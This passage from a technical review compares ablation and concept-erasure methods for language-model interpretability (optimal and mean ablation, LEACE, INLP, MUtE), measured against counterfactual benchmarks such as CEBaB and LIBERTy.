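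| Replacement | Divergence in the one-number example | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's loss in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.13 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.64 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.285 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.282 | 100% |

In the one-number example, the best constant is 4.7, so the mean is almost as good. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation typically caused about three times the loss of optimal ablation, so a mean is not always a harmless replacement. Counterfactual ablation was much closer to optimal ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 88.9% of the loss that counterfactual ablation did. Optimal and counterfactual ablation ranked components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation.

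*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found zero ablation too aggressive. More components had to stay active for the reduced model to keep performing well, perhaps because the zeros gave later components inputs outside the range they had learned to handle. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations in networks, includes optimal ablation among its replacements. This method starts from the mean, adjusts the vector to lower the model's prediction loss on training data, and uses separate validation data to decide when to stop.

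Li and Janson allow the ablated component to be a direction in the embedding, so a researcher could delete the number direction and then add back the constant along it that minimizes the loss. This choice of constant would give a cautious estimate of the effect. LEACE instead replaces the deleted component with a value that can depend on the rest of the embedding, so Li and Janson's theorem does not apply to it, and it may cause less loss than any constant.

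But the least harmful constant need not represent "no value". In the one-number example, it gives "locks" a probability of 0.65, because singular subjects are more common and favouring them reduces the average loss. The balanced probe would give this edit a completeness of only 0.70. The best baseline for measuring what the model loses can therefore differ from the ideal that completeness assumes. Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing may remain, since every value of a component might carry information the model uses. Canby and colleagues raise a similar objection, that the network may have no neutral value at all for some concepts.

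### Checking against texts that lack the concept

For other concepts, a real text without a value does exist. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect of the meal changed and everything else stayed the same. The collection has 15,089 texts, including the edits. Each text has a label of positive, negative or unknown for food, service, ambiance and noise, and "unknown" means the review doesn't mention the aspect.

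In one illustration, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and gets four stars out of five. The rating falls to two if the review calls the lobster terrible, and to three if it doesn't mention the lobster. A researcher can run a model on the original review and on the version without lobster, and use the difference in output as the true effect of removing the food's value. An eraser's estimate of that effect should match this difference.

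These reviews also show a problem with the uniform goal. A good probe with three outputs should be certain that the food's value in the third review is "unknown". That prediction scores exactly 0 on completeness for nullifying edits, because it is as far as possible from one third for each value. So a true nullified input, when one exists, would get the lowest possible score. If "unknown" is one of the concept's values, removing the mention of food is better described as a counterfactual intervention, do(food=unknown).

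Abraham and colleagues tested INLP and several other methods of explaining a model's predictions. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired labels and uses the model's output for that review. The comparison requires more than a nullifying edit can provide, because INLP receives neither the aspect's original value nor its new one. For a given review, it must therefore give the same estimate whether the food becomes terrible or goes unmentioned, even though the true effects of these two changes can be very different.

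People who rewrite a review may also change more than they intend, or miss a change that would naturally follow. *LIBERTy* replaces human rewriters with an artificial process that generates texts. A set of equations determines the values of concepts such as symptoms, and the language model GPT-4o turns these values into a text. To produce a counterfactual, the benchmark changes one concept, recalculates those that depend on it, and has GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same narrative template and background details about the writer, and with no randomness. This gives exact effects, but only for the artificial process.

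The benchmark scores LEACE only on symptoms, which a patient can lack. If missing inputs were the main weakness of nullification, LEACE should do fairly well on them, but it does not.

| Method, disease-detection data | Error in estimated effects | Agreement on the order of effects |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual texts written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Closest real text, found with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.36 | 0.75 |

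A lower error is better, and so is a higher agreement, which is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the model's output. LEACE's figures cover only models with open weights, while those for the other methods also include GPT-4o, so the comparison is approximate. LEACE did better at the coarser task of identifying the most influential symptoms. For DeBERTa, one of the models, two of the three symptoms that LEACE ranked highest were among the true top three.

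The poor scores may again be due to where the edit leaves the embedding. LEACE moves a patient's embedding to somewhere between those of patients with the symptom and those without it, rather than to where it would be if the symptom were absent. The edited embedding gives no linear evidence about whether the patient has a headache, but the benchmark's counterfactual texts test only the case where the patient does not have one. The best-performing method finds a real text with the desired value, so the model never has to process an artificial embedding.

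### Counterfactual embeddings can also be invalid

Even when a counterfactual sentence exists, an edit may not reproduce its embedding. Lepori and colleagues tested this in their small arithmetic models. They froze a probe that predicted an intermediate value, such as a² in the task a² − b², and adjusted the embedding until the probe predicted another value. They then passed the new embedding to the model and checked whether its answer was correct for the new value.

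For a² and b², the adjustment fooled both linear and nonlinear probes every time, but the model gave the expected answer only about 1% of the time. Several other methods indicated that the model computed a² and b², so the failure probably did not mean that it ignored them. In the second model, which had learned two tasks, the adjustment again fooled the probes every time, but the model gave the expected answer in only 1.5% to 3.0% of cases. Even when the adjustment changed a value irrelevant to the task, the model kept its original answer only about 2% of the time.

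Lepori and colleagues conclude that these embeddings act as adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier gives a chosen output even though they lack the property it describes. The edits produced the intended probe output but left the model unable to use the embedding. Measuring completeness with the same probe would have given them an almost perfect score. Canby and colleagues reduce this risk by evaluating each edit with a validation probe that they trained on separate data.

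The result does not hold for every counterfactual edit. After AlterRep, BERT's accuracy on verb agreement fell almost to zero. BERT had only two verb forms to choose from, so general damage would more likely have left its accuracy near one half. The edit seems to have made BERT treat singular subjects as plural and plural ones as singular. Researchers can also check a counterfactual edit directly by comparing the edited embedding for "the boy with the keys" with the one BERT computes for "the boys with the keys". For a concept like number, a nullifying edit has no such sentence to compare against, which gives counterfactual edits an advantage even though they can fail badly.

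### Defining the erased point by its counterfactuals

*MUtE* offers a way to interpret a nullified embedding even if no sentence produces it. In an ideal erasure, the edited embeddings must have the same distribution for every value of the concept, and the original embedding must be exactly recoverable from the edited one and the value. An edit that meets both requirements applies a separate reversible function for each value, f₁ for singular subjects and f₂ for plural ones, and both functions produce the same distribution.

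These functions also produce counterfactuals. Applying f₁ and then the inverse of f₂ makes a singular subject plural. The singular embedding and its plural counterpart therefore have the same erased embedding, which represents what they have in common. On this account, the erased embedding is valid if it links the right pairs, which can be tested with real sentences.

The two requirements alone do not determine the pairs. Suppose singular subjects are normally distributed around 4 and plural ones around 6, both with a variance of 1. Subtracting 4 from the singular embeddings and 6 from the plural ones gives both groups the same distribution, centred on 0. A singular embedding at 4.3 and a plural one at 6.3 both become 0.3, so they are counterparts. We could instead map each plural embedding x to 6 − x. This gives the same shared distribution and is just as reversible, but the counterpart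 of 4.3 is now 5.7. Both erasures are perfect by the definition, but at most one can match the real effect of changing "boy" to "boys".

*MUtE* chooses between such solutions by assuming that changing the value mostly shifts embeddings by a constant amount. Its algorithm first aligns the groups' medians, then corrects the remaining differences in their distributions.

The theory also assumes that a classifier can identify each embedding's original value without error, because that value determines which function the edit applies. When the groups overlap, the edit applies the wrong function to some embeddings. If a singular subject at 5.3 is mistaken for a plural one, it becomes −0.7 instead of 1.3. In tests on artificial data, misclassified embeddings moved in roughly the opposite direction from the one intended.

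The theory's requirements also don't determine where the erased embeddings should be. In the one-number example, adding 5 to all of them would satisfy the requirements equally well, but a frozen model might respond very differently. The algorithm centres them on zero, which suits the new classifiers that *MUtE* trains on them but may place them far from anything a frozen layer has processed. The counterfactual embeddings are more useful for causal probing because they are meant to have the same distribution as real ones.

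*MUtE* tests those embeddings against real texts. It changes the gender in the embeddings of 628 short biographies and turns the results back into text with a trained decoder. The reference texts are the same biographies with gendered words swapped by rule. In the table, BLEU measures how much of the wording matches the reference, with 100 for an identical text.

| Source of the decoded text | Gendered words that match the new gender | BLEU |
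|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the reference text | 98% | 78.7 |
| Shift by the difference between class means | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport | 65% | 60.5 |
| *MUtE* | 85% | 32.9 |

The shift and linear optimal transport, which also matches the groups' covariances, often failed to change the gender. *MUtE* changed it far more reliably but matched much less of the reference wording. In one example, it changed a man to a woman but also swapped Pennsylvania, where he had earned a degree, with South Carolina, where he had earned a doctorate. The paper argues that the simpler edits have high overlap because they change too little. That can't be the whole explanation, since the embeddings of the reference texts achieved both a nearly complete change of gender and the highest overlap. The counterfactual mapping must cause some of the lost wording, so the pairs that share an erased embedding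 differ in more than gender.
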